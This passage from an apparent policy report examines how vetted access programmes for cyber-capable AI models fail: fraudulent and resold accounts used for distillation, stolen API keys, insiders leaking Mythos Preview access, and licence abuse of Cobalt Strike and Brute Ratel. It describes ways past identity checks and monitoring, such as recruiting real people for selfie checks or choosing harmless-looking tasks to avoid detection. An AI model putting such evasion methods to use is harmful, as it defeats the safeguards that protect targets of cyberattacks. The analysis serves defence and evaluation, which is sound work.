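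Applicants to an access programme and their documents also differ from those in these tests. A security researcher may hold a passport from almost any country, but the 2025 document test used cards from two US states. A system that has learned to recognise a Maryland driving licence could be much worse at judging an unfamiliar foreign document, and its errors would then affect researchers from particular countries.

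Tests of live-person detection measure how a system responds to deceptive objects, such as masks and photographs, presented to the camera. An attacker may instead feed an AI-generated face directly into the software in place of the camera's picture. To block this, the software must confirm where the picture came from, so a perfect score against masks and photographs does not show that a system would stop the attack. Software that can spot a badly altered identity card may also fail to recognise a fake image that a model has generated from scratch.

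The Homeland Security tests mainly measure how well the three steps detect forged and stolen identities, because none of the steps can detect someone who willingly lends an attacker their identity.

### A test of the buyer's purpose

Suppliers of synthetic DNA face a problem similar to that of AI developers. Most customers do legitimate research, but a few orders could help someone cause great harm. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have voluntarily screened orders since 2009, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Dozens of suppliers do not belong to the group.

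To test how well DNA suppliers screen orders, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had his laboratory order genetic material from a dangerous virus. He writes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the material was "surprisingly easy" to obtain, even from companies that screen orders. One of his concerns was that a supplier might ship hazardous material without proof that the buyer had biosafety approval.

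Screening a DNA order is like running a classifier on a request to a model, while asking for biosafety approval is closer to vetting. The approval comes from someone other than the buyer and covers a particular kind of work. For a penetration test, the nearest equivalent is written permission from the target's owner, which the access programmes mostly do not verify. Esvelt's experiment suggests that checks focused on what customers request can miss whether they should have it. The experiment cannot show how often AI developers make that mistake, because they examine applicants in other ways and can monitor customers after admitting them, whereas a DNA supplier loses control of its product when it ships the order.

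### The false-acceptance rate of an access programme

No experiment appears to have measured how often an AI access programme admits someone it should have refused. The closest public evidence is the verification fault that led OpenAI to remove access from some individual Blue accounts, but OpenAI did not say whether impostors held any of the accounts.

A developer could measure its false-acceptance rate by having outside testers submit false applications without telling its reviewers. The testers would need the developer's permission, and legal advice on any forged documents. They could vary the applications at random, as Findley and colleagues did, to learn whether reviewers notice a suspicious owner or an implausible client history. The test would also have to include unusual but honest applicants, since reviewers who refused everyone would have a false-acceptance rate of zero.

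Measuring precisely how often reviewers accept impostors would take many test applications. If reviewers refused all 30 impostors in a test, the true acceptance rate could still be almost 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, they would have to refuse about 300 in a row. A test of that size may be practical for Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Blue, but the most restricted tiers probably receive too few applications for 300 false ones to go unnoticed.

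The result would also depend on who played the impostors. The risky customers in Global Shell Games were deliberately obvious, and a state group would prepare a much better story, so the rate at which amateurs passed the checks would be a minimum for professionals. A developer could narrow that gap by giving testers months to build a company with a real website, staff and clients. It could then record whether its reviewers approved the company and how long its monitoring took to discover the deception.

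## What agencies and developers report about resold and stolen accounts

Until a developer runs such a test, the evidence from working services comes from abuse that agencies and companies happen to notice. The latest official account is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 24 November 2026. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents ranging from outages to compromised systems.

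The attackers used what the officials call agentic offensive frameworks, software originally written for red teams that lets a model carry out much of a break-in by itself. According to the officials quoted in Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the attacks have become so fast, persistent and cheap because attackers combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An open-weight model requires no account, and a reseller has already obtained one, so the attacker avoids a developer's check either way.

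The NCSC did not consider the attacks new in kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited known weaknesses and that the frameworks gave them no capability a typical attacker had lacked. The frameworks search more thoroughly than a person would, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale. They also make a lot of noise on a network, which helps defenders spot them, though the NCSC warned that future versions may be quieter. It said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

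This could mean that gates work, because attackers are making do with weaker models. It could also mean that attackers don't need the gated models while so many organisations leave known flaws unfixed. Neither Johnson nor Martin says how many incidents there were or separates attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. Better account checks could affect only the second group.

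Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina as an example of how little an attacker may need. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness in how websites query their databases. Loui said that many groups do well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Strict checks on users of Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber therefore do little to protect a hospital whose patient portal has such a flaw.

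### Fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude

The largest published figures on false accounts concern distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from distilling Claude and does not sell access in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

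Anthropic traced the accounts by comparing network addresses, payment patterns and the technical data attached to requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same activity corroborated some of the findings. The three developers had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, Just Security reported.

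The developers mostly bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes further cases. The table gives its figures for the campaigns with the clearest counts.

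| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | More than 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
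| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 over ten of those days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not stated |

Alibaba's campaign alone produced more than nine times as many exchanges as the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ, so the figures do not measure how fast the practice is growing. Bans had not stopped it, however. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to the second.

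The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the amount of abuse. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Limiting how many accounts one identity document can open would have made the campaign more expensive, but each account that got through could still have run hundreds of exchanges a day.

Most of these figures are weak evidence of how well identity checks work, because ordinary accounts don't always require them. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail but does not report how many pass. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who reported that resellers had got past photo-ID and selfie checks by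 recruiting real people to complete them.

Qian's research also suggests that each new control has created a market for evading it, without reducing unauthorised access overall. Resellers' low prices, in some cases as little as 10 per cent of the official rate, seem to support this, but they are a poor measure of what it costs to pass a check. Resellers also save money by using stolen payment cards, splitting subscriptions between customers and supplying cheaper models than they advertise, and they earn more by selling their customers' conversations as training data. A check could therefore raise a reseller's costs considerably without changing its prices much.

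### Stolen keys

A thief who has a customer's API key doesn't need a false identity. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to produce illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, where customers had exposed them by mistake.

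Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December, and a court let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the company had identified two more people in the United States. Some members of the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, wrote the tools. Others adapted them and sold access at different prices, and the buyers made sexual images, including images of celebrities. In its complaint, Microsoft also alleged that one defendant's software used what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

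The case shows that a company can trace and sue resellers in several countries, even when they hide behind other people's accounts, but the process is slow. About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. The buyers wanted to generate pictures rather than exploits, and Microsoft did not accuse them of using the models to hack anyone.

Anthropic's September cases involve hacking. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The attacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. In a separate case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

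Anthropic points out that an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it to run computing at someone else's expense, and make an attack look like the work of the key's owner. The activist did the last of these by spreading requests across many stolen keys, so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic.

An intruder would be even better disguised on a vetted account. Monitoring software can easily notice when a bakery's key suddenly starts producing exploits, but the developer expects exploits from the key of a firm that tests a hospital's portal. The intruder's targets, and perhaps working hours, would still be unfamiliar, but the developer doesn't normally know which targets a testing firm's clients have approved.

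The short-lived credentials that Anthropic requires in its programme should help with thefts like these, because a key that expires after seven days could not have supported attacks lasting three weeks or a month. But some thieves install software on the victim's computer that keeps collecting new logins as the old ones expire. Replacing keys doesn't stop this, which is a reason to require company-controlled devices as well.

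### What resellers deliver

Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers on underground forums who openly advertise stolen session tokens for AI services. These tokens keep a user logged in. Okta sells login security, so it has an interest in the problem, and the sellers have an interest in convincing customers that the goods are real.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany studied services that sell indirect access to well-known models, bypass regional restrictions and do not disclose where their access comes from. They began with the published code of papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 had used at least one such service. By searching for other code that contacted the same addresses, they eventually found 17 services,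 used in 187 papers.

Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up the work. Many of the customers were academics in places such as China where the official service is unavailable, so a large market in resold access is not evidence of an equally large number of attackers.

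Zhang and colleagues chose three of the services for close testing, based on their popularity and range of models. They requested eight models from each, for 24 combinations of service and model. They compared the three services' answers to questions in mathematics, science, medicine and law with those from the official services, and also tested responses to harmful requests. To identify the model behind each service, they used a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

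In 11 of the 24 combinations, or 46 per cent, the fingerprint matched a different model than the one advertised. In another three, it matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small open-weight model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on services they had set up, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of those running the advertised model and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. Errors in the method are therefore unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

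Not all the mismatches point to cheating. In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family. A reseller would not save money by supplying GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5-mini, so carelessness or a fingerprinting error is at least as likely as cheating. Poor performance doesn't prove substitution either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent on the medical questions through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through all three resellers, yet its fingerprint matched the advertised model each time.

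Counting advertisements therefore overstates how many attackers have the model they think they bought. Someone who pays for a leading model but receives a small open-weight one is little better off than if they had downloaded it themselves. But 13 of the 24 combinations matched the advertised model, so resellers do not always cheat their buyers. The audit did not include Claude or test hacking skills, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend its results to the other 14 services.

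Anthropic found that a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to another model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. One of those customers was handling data from a Russian defence agency. People whom Anthropic would have refused were using Claude without knowing it, and no check on the account holder could have identified them.

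### Did the banned users have vetted accounts?

Threat reports rarely mention whether a banned user had passed any check. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) has the largest sample, 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. It does not report vetted and unvetted accounts separately, and much of that period predates the access programmes of 2026.

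Even a breakdown showing no vetted accounts would prove little. If vetted customers held one in every 10,000 accounts and were as likely as anyone else to attack someone, a random sample of 832 banned accounts would have about a 92 per cent chance of including none of them. To compare the groups, Anthropic would have to publish the rate of misuse in each, not just a list of cases.

The September report is more useful here because it names the models involved. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but none on Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence that the strictest access restrictions work, since Mythos was available only to chosen customers. But few people had access to it, and outsiders did gain unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, so the absence of known attacks doesn't show that only approved people used it. An attacker who used Opus or Sonnet didn't necessarily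 have an ordinary account, because Anthropic's verification programme covered those models too.

Reports from other developers don't settle the question either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) consists of case studies of scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals. Google reports that attackers seek anonymous access to the premium tiers of AI models through intermediaries and automated registration, and abuse free trials to cover the cost. Those tiers require a subscription, which is a much weaker barrier than an assessment of the customer's business.

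Most of this evidence therefore concerns ordinary accounts, many opened for people in regions the developer excludes. It applies best to the lowest tiers, Defense Access and Blue, which individuals can join. It is harder to apply to the higher tiers, because a penetration-testing firm with a year-old registration, certified staff and a record of client work takes far longer to replace than an ordinary account.

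Some attackers nevertheless seem to want more than ordinary accounts. In February, Anthropic said that people most commonly set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting programmes for security research, education and start-ups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. It did not say whether any safeguards had been relaxed for the impostors in the research programmes. In September, it reported that some groups had sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

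One Russian-speaking criminal group stole API keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways of getting it, all of which failed. The group also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions, although Anthropic does not report that the group did this to join an access programme. This is the best public example of a determined attacker failing to reach a restricted model, but it is only one case.

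Restrictions on one model can also push an attacker to other models, even without an identity check. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity training data from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

A few of the attackers had backgrounds that might have impressed a reviewer. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included a student who had interned at one security company and was applying for an offensive role at another. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, a vetting programme could easily have confirmed those bounties.

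### Abuse that developers miss

Developers choose which cases to publish from those they have found. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. It selected the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to analyse them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds misuse through detection software, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Each is more likely to catch a conspicuous attacker than a careful one.

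A single developer may also see only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages. A group could plan a break-in with one company's model and write the exploit with another's, and each company might see only harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's investigators shared their findings with other developers in several cases, but sharing only helps once someone has become suspicious.

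Signs that once separated dangerous attackers from amateurs have also become less useful. Among the 832 accounts, the least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The more dangerous attackers stood out because they built software that let the model link the stages of an attack with little human help. Legitimate red teams also build such software, so this signal may be the least reliable one in the higher tiers, even though it works best on ordinary accounts.

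Outside tips offer a rough way to estimate how much abuse a developer misses. Anthropic investigated a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. Suppose outsiders reported 50 abusive accounts in a year and the developer had already found 40 of them. If outsiders were equally likely to notice every kind of abuse, that would suggest the developer detects about 80 per cent of abusive accounts. The assumption is doubtful, because some kinds of abuse are easy for everyone to see, and the true rate would then be lower. Developers already have the records to make this comparison, and could publish it separately for ordinary and vetted accounts.

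Developers could learn less about vetted customers who are exempt from data retention. If someone stole such a customer's access, the developer might have nothing to examine. The main evidence would then be the customer's own logs, which the intruder might also have had access to.

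## Cases in which vetted products reached the wrong users

Most abuse that AI developers report comes from ordinary accounts, many of them resold. Only a few public cases involve a product reserved for approved customers. The AI cases all date from 2026. The older ones involve commercial penetration-testing software, whose makers vetted buyers before AI models became good at hacking.

### Claude Mythos Preview

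On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of other people had gained access on the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that looks for information about unreleased models.

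One member of the group, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, had permission to use some of them for that work. The group combined this person's access with information leaked from Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg at length, reports that the group also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The weakness was in Anthropic's control over a supplier, because permission to evaluate some models apparently made it possible to reach others. Its choice of partners was not the check that failed, since the group did not pose as a Glasswing partner.

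Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who appears to be the contractor's worker whose access the group used. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, so the evidence that the group had access is strong. The person also said that the group had never given Mythos a cybersecurity task and preferred jobs such as building simple websites, to try to avoid detection. This evidence about what the group did with the model is weaker, because someone in that position has good reason to make the episode sound harmless.

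Reuters (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic added that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published two days after Bloomberg's story, reported that the group still had access. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. No later finding appears to be public, so it is unclear what Anthropic changed.

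The group's caution shows a limit of monitoring. A system designed to detect exploits and malware is unlikely to flag a request for a simple website. In this case, the best warning sign would have been that the request came from someone who should not have had access to Mythos.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. Some invented figures illustrate his reasoning. If 5,000 people have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is about 39 per cent. For a single organisation with 75 users, the limit that Anthropic later set for Red Team Access, the chance is below 1 per cent. But for 200 such organisations, with 15,000 users in total, it is about 78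 per cent. A limit on each customer therefore does little to prevent leaks if the number of customers keeps growing.

Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could gain access, China must already have done so. He may be right, but the Discord group started with an insider's permission, so its success does not show that anyone else had the same opportunity.

### A partner the US government rejected

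In June, US officials objected to Anthropic's approval of SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, as a customer. The company was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing early that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. Officials were alarmed by what they saw as the company's ties to China, and Anthropic immediately ended SK Telecom's access when the White House told it to, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

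SK Telecom denied having any such ties. The wider SK Group has major business interests in China, and SK Telecom held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. The officials were reportedly concerned about these connections, rather than anything SK Telecom had done with Mythos. The case is therefore a disagreement about whom to trust, and does not show that an impostor deceived Anthropic.

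The disagreement was partly about procedure. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations to approve, then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. Officials noticed the Korean company while checking the additions. Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that the administration considered export controls at that point but held off once Anthropic revoked the company's access.

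Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners largely for the importance of the systems they protect, and a national phone network meets that criterion. The government was more concerned about foreign influence. An honest applicant can do well on one criterion and badly on the other, so even perfect identity checks would not have prevented this dispute.

### The verification error in Daybreak Blue

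OpenAI had a problem in its verification process. According to a notice on its help pages, the company corrected a technical issue and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. "This was our error," OpenAI wrote. It told the users to reapply but did not promise to restore their access.

One user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that Blue access had vanished on 19 August, nine days after OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. The user added that several other verified customers seemed to have lost access at about the same time. According to a post in the thread, access disappeared one day after it was working normally. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, another user reported losing access after more than a month, with no email or warning, and then failing the new verification.

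A few forum posts can't show how many accounts were affected. But if all these users lost access for the same reason, the fault affected both new and older approvals, including some from before the August change.

The fault may have let some applicants skip part of the check, so that OpenAI removed people it had wrongly accepted, or it may have damaged the records of people who had passed properly, so that OpenAI shut out legitimate users. The number who failed on reapplying would not show which happened, because OpenAI judged them under its current requirements, which may have been stricter than the original ones. OpenAI does not report that anyone misused the affected accounts.

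### Conti and the Cobalt Strike licence

Red teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, to imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. It helps them explore the network and control the machines they reach. Ransomware gangs need to do the same before they lock a victim's files, so the program's maker sells it only to vetted customers.

In 2021, the Conti ransomware gang spent several months and $60,000 obtaining a valid licence, according to Krebs on Security (2022). About $30,000 appears to have paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the gang. A check on whether the buyer existed and did real business would have found nothing wrong.

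The purchase became public only because a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of Conti's internal chats in February 2022, after the gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The chats are good evidence because the members were discussing their own spending and did not expect outsiders to read them. But they cover only the gang's side of the purchase, not how carefully the vendor examined the intermediary or whether the vendor had doubts.

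The intermediary's fee doubled the price, but Conti could afford it. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the gang took in at least $180 million in 2021, so the fee was less than 0.02 per cent of its income. The fee was close to the $20,000 that the well-funded gang in the screening example paid for its false front. An extra $30,000 might deter a lone criminal, but it was unlikely to deter Conti.

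The gang also operated like a business. It had between 65 and just over 100 workers, and a human resources department that paid for access to job-hunting websites. The gang spent several thousand dollars a month on security and antivirus tools, partly to test whether they detected its malware. A vendor that looked only for unusual purchasing habits might have mistaken the gang for an ordinary technology company.

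Still, Conti's willingness to pay is some evidence that the vetting had an effect. Criminals could already get stolen licences and cracked copies (altered to run without a valid licence). The gang still thought a genuine licence was worth $60,000 and months of work, which suggests that the illicit versions were a poor substitute for at least some of its purposes.

### Two claims about Brute Ratel

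Brute Ratel is a newer program of the same kind. In July 2022, a licence cost $2,500 per user per year, and buyers had to verify a business email address, according to Tech Newsday's *Ransomware, Hacking Groups Transition To Brute Ratel From Cobalt Strike* (2022). That check is weak because anyone who sets up a company and a website can create a business email address.

That month, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that attackers were using Brute Ratel, and said they suspected APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. The program appealed to attackers because almost no security software recognised it as malicious. SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* summarises two explanations of how attackers had obtained licences.

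Chetan Nayak, who developed Brute Ratel, said that a disgruntled employee of one of his customers had leaked the licence used in the campaign that Palo Alto Networks described. If so, Nayak had approved a legitimate buyer, and the failure came later, inside the buyer's organisation. Nayak was well placed to know whose licence it was, but he also had an interest in showing that his vetting had worked.

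Vitali Kremez, the chief executive of the security company AdvIntel, said that former members of Conti had taken a different route, creating fake US companies to pass the verification and obtain licences. His company investigated criminal groups, so he may well have had direct evidence, but he did not publicly name the fake companies or say how many there were. SC Media and Tech Newsday both took his statement from a report by the news site BleepingComputer, so their articles do not confirm it independently.

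Both explanations could be true, since they concern different attackers. Kremez's claim is also plausible because many providers in the shell-company experiment offered to set up a company without asking for proper identification.

### Routes past the checks

The table sorts the cases by the route each user took. Two cases fit none of the three routes, because nobody had to deceive the seller or take over an account.

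| Case | Who got in | Route | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute Ratel, fake US companies | Former Conti members | Shell company | Statement by one security executive |
| Cobalt Strike | Conti | Borrowed identity of a real company | The gang's leaked chats |
| Brute Ratel, leaked licence | Attackers with suspected links to APT29 | Account compromise by an insider | Statement by the software's developer |
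| Mythos Preview | Discord group | Account compromise by an insider | Participant's account, screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Daybreak Blue | Not known | Fault in the developer's process | OpenAI's admission |
| SK Telecom | An approved partner | Disputed judgement | Press reports of US officials' concerns |

Anthropic's current rules for small testing firms would make fake companies harder to use. Someone who registered a company last month to buy Brute Ratel would not qualify for Red Team Access. A patient group could still set up a company in advance, but it would have to recruit qualified people or invent a much more detailed history.

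Those rules would be less effective against the intermediary that Conti paid. A real testing firm in financial trouble could have accreditations, staff and satisfied clients, and still accept $30,000 to help a gang. Background checks on employees would not help if the owner had made the deal. The developer would have to monitor how the firm used its access after admission.

The account-security conditions have a similar weakness. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials stop a thief from logging in, but they work only if the approved user wants to keep other people out. The Mythos contractor's worker reportedly helped the group, and the employee who leaked the Brute Ratel licence acted deliberately. A willing insider can use their own hardware key and let someone else type the request. Allowing access only from devices that the organisation manages makes this riskier for the insider, because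 the employer may be able to see what the device is doing.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that the Mythos release had failed at "its weakest link". He said that access controls are policies, and that policies fail. A developer can make some of these policies harder to break by building them into its systems, for example by requiring a separate permission for each restricted model, so that a contractor approved to evaluate one could not open another.

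### Copied software and hosted models

Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel run on computers that the buyer controls. The vendor can vet the buyer and refuse to renew a licence, but it has no direct way to disable a cracked copy. The vendor may not know the copy exists until investigators find it in an attack.

To limit the damage, Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, had to pursue the servers on which criminals ran unauthorised copies. In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about threats, obtained a US court order against some of this infrastructure. In June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave internet companies a list of 690 addresses linked to illicit copies. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the companies had taken down 593 of them by the end of the week.

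Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years. The figure is Fortra's own count and covers only the copies that investigators could see. Some attackers may have hidden their copies better or moved to other tools. The campaign took years of work by companies, courts and police in many countries, and it did not remove every copy.

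A hosted model such as Mythos runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model. If the developer discovers that a customer has lied, it can close the account. It can also cancel a copied password or key, so these don't work for long. But if someone stole the model's weights, they could run their own copy, and the developer could not cut off their access.

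Hosting a model also lets an AI developer keep and examine customers' requests, unless a customer is exempt from data retention. The maker of Cobalt Strike, by contrast, normally cannot see what a customer does with the program. If Anthropic or its vendor kept records of the Discord group's activity, they could check whether the group really avoided cybersecurity work.

These advantages depend on the developer noticing that something is wrong. The Discord group reportedly used Mythos regularly for two weeks before Bloomberg published its story. A hostile group could have used that time to find flaws and write exploits that would still work after Anthropic closed the account.

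A developer can switch off a model quickly, but without good information about its users it may have to cut off all of them. According to a letter from five members of the U.S. Senate (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report of a way to bypass the safeguards, and it also covered foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later.

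Anthropic could withdraw access quickly, whereas no software vendor could have recalled every copy of Cobalt Strike in an afternoon. But it had to cut off many legitimate users to comply with an order about only some of them. Identity proofing would have let it act more selectively if it had recorded nationality and known who was using each organisation's account. Checking the passport of the person who submits a company's application would not have been enough.

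### The attackers who were turned away

Each case became public for reasons largely unrelated to how well the vetting worked. A participant spoke to Bloomberg, a researcher leaked a gang's chats, security analysts found Brute Ratel in an attack, and Daybreak users complained when they lost access.

The cases also do not show how many attackers the checks stopped. Suppose that three fake companies obtained a licence for a program. If the vendor had refused three other fake companies, its check failed half the time, but if it had refused 297, the check failed only 1 per cent of the time. The public would know about the same three companies in either case. Deterred attackers are even harder to count, because someone who sees the requirements and gives up never applies.

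The cases also don't show how much harm the vetting failures caused. Conti was already a successful gang before it bought its licence, and it might have carried out the same attacks with a cracked copy. To estimate the licence's effect, investigators would need to know which attacks depended on it. In the Mythos case, the group said it had carried out no attacks.

Vendors and developers could fill part of this gap by publishing how many applications they refuse for suspected deception and how many approved customers they later remove for the same reason. They would have to count these separately from ordinary refusals, such as those for missing documents or an unsupported region. The figures would still omit impostors whom nobody caught. Attackers' own records could help with those cases, because a gang may record its successful purchases as well as its failed ones. Conti's leaked chats are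 valuable for that reason, but such leaks are rare.

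## What happened when a few firms had a stronger model first

The known cases of leaked and misused access show little about what approved customers achieved with their products. The evidence is better for Claude Mythos Preview, because software makers usually publish an entry in the CVE catalogue when they fix a flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses those entries to compare firms that had the model from spring 2026 with firms that did not.

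### Who had the model

The study follows 13 large US organisations, which Mosk calls the Glasswing firms. Twelve were launch partners of Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. IBM joined on 19 May. The firms could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. Many had already been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project on 7 April.

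The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred them from all its models throughout the period, so none could join at the launch or when the project grew in June. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but adding them changes almost nothing because the nine in the sample disclosed only ten flaws between them.

Mosk also compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Intel and SAP. That comparison stops at the end of May because some of the 26 may have received the model in June. It may still understate the benefit of access, because some of the 26 could be among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that also received the model in April.

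### Comparing changes

The Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws than the Chinese firms even before Glasswing firms had Mythos, so comparing totals would be misleading. Mosk instead uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose one firm goes from 20 disclosures a month to 50 after getting the model, while a firm without it goes from four to five. The first firm's disclosures grew by a factor of 2.5 and the second's by a factor of 1.25. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, access to the model doubled the first firm's disclosures.

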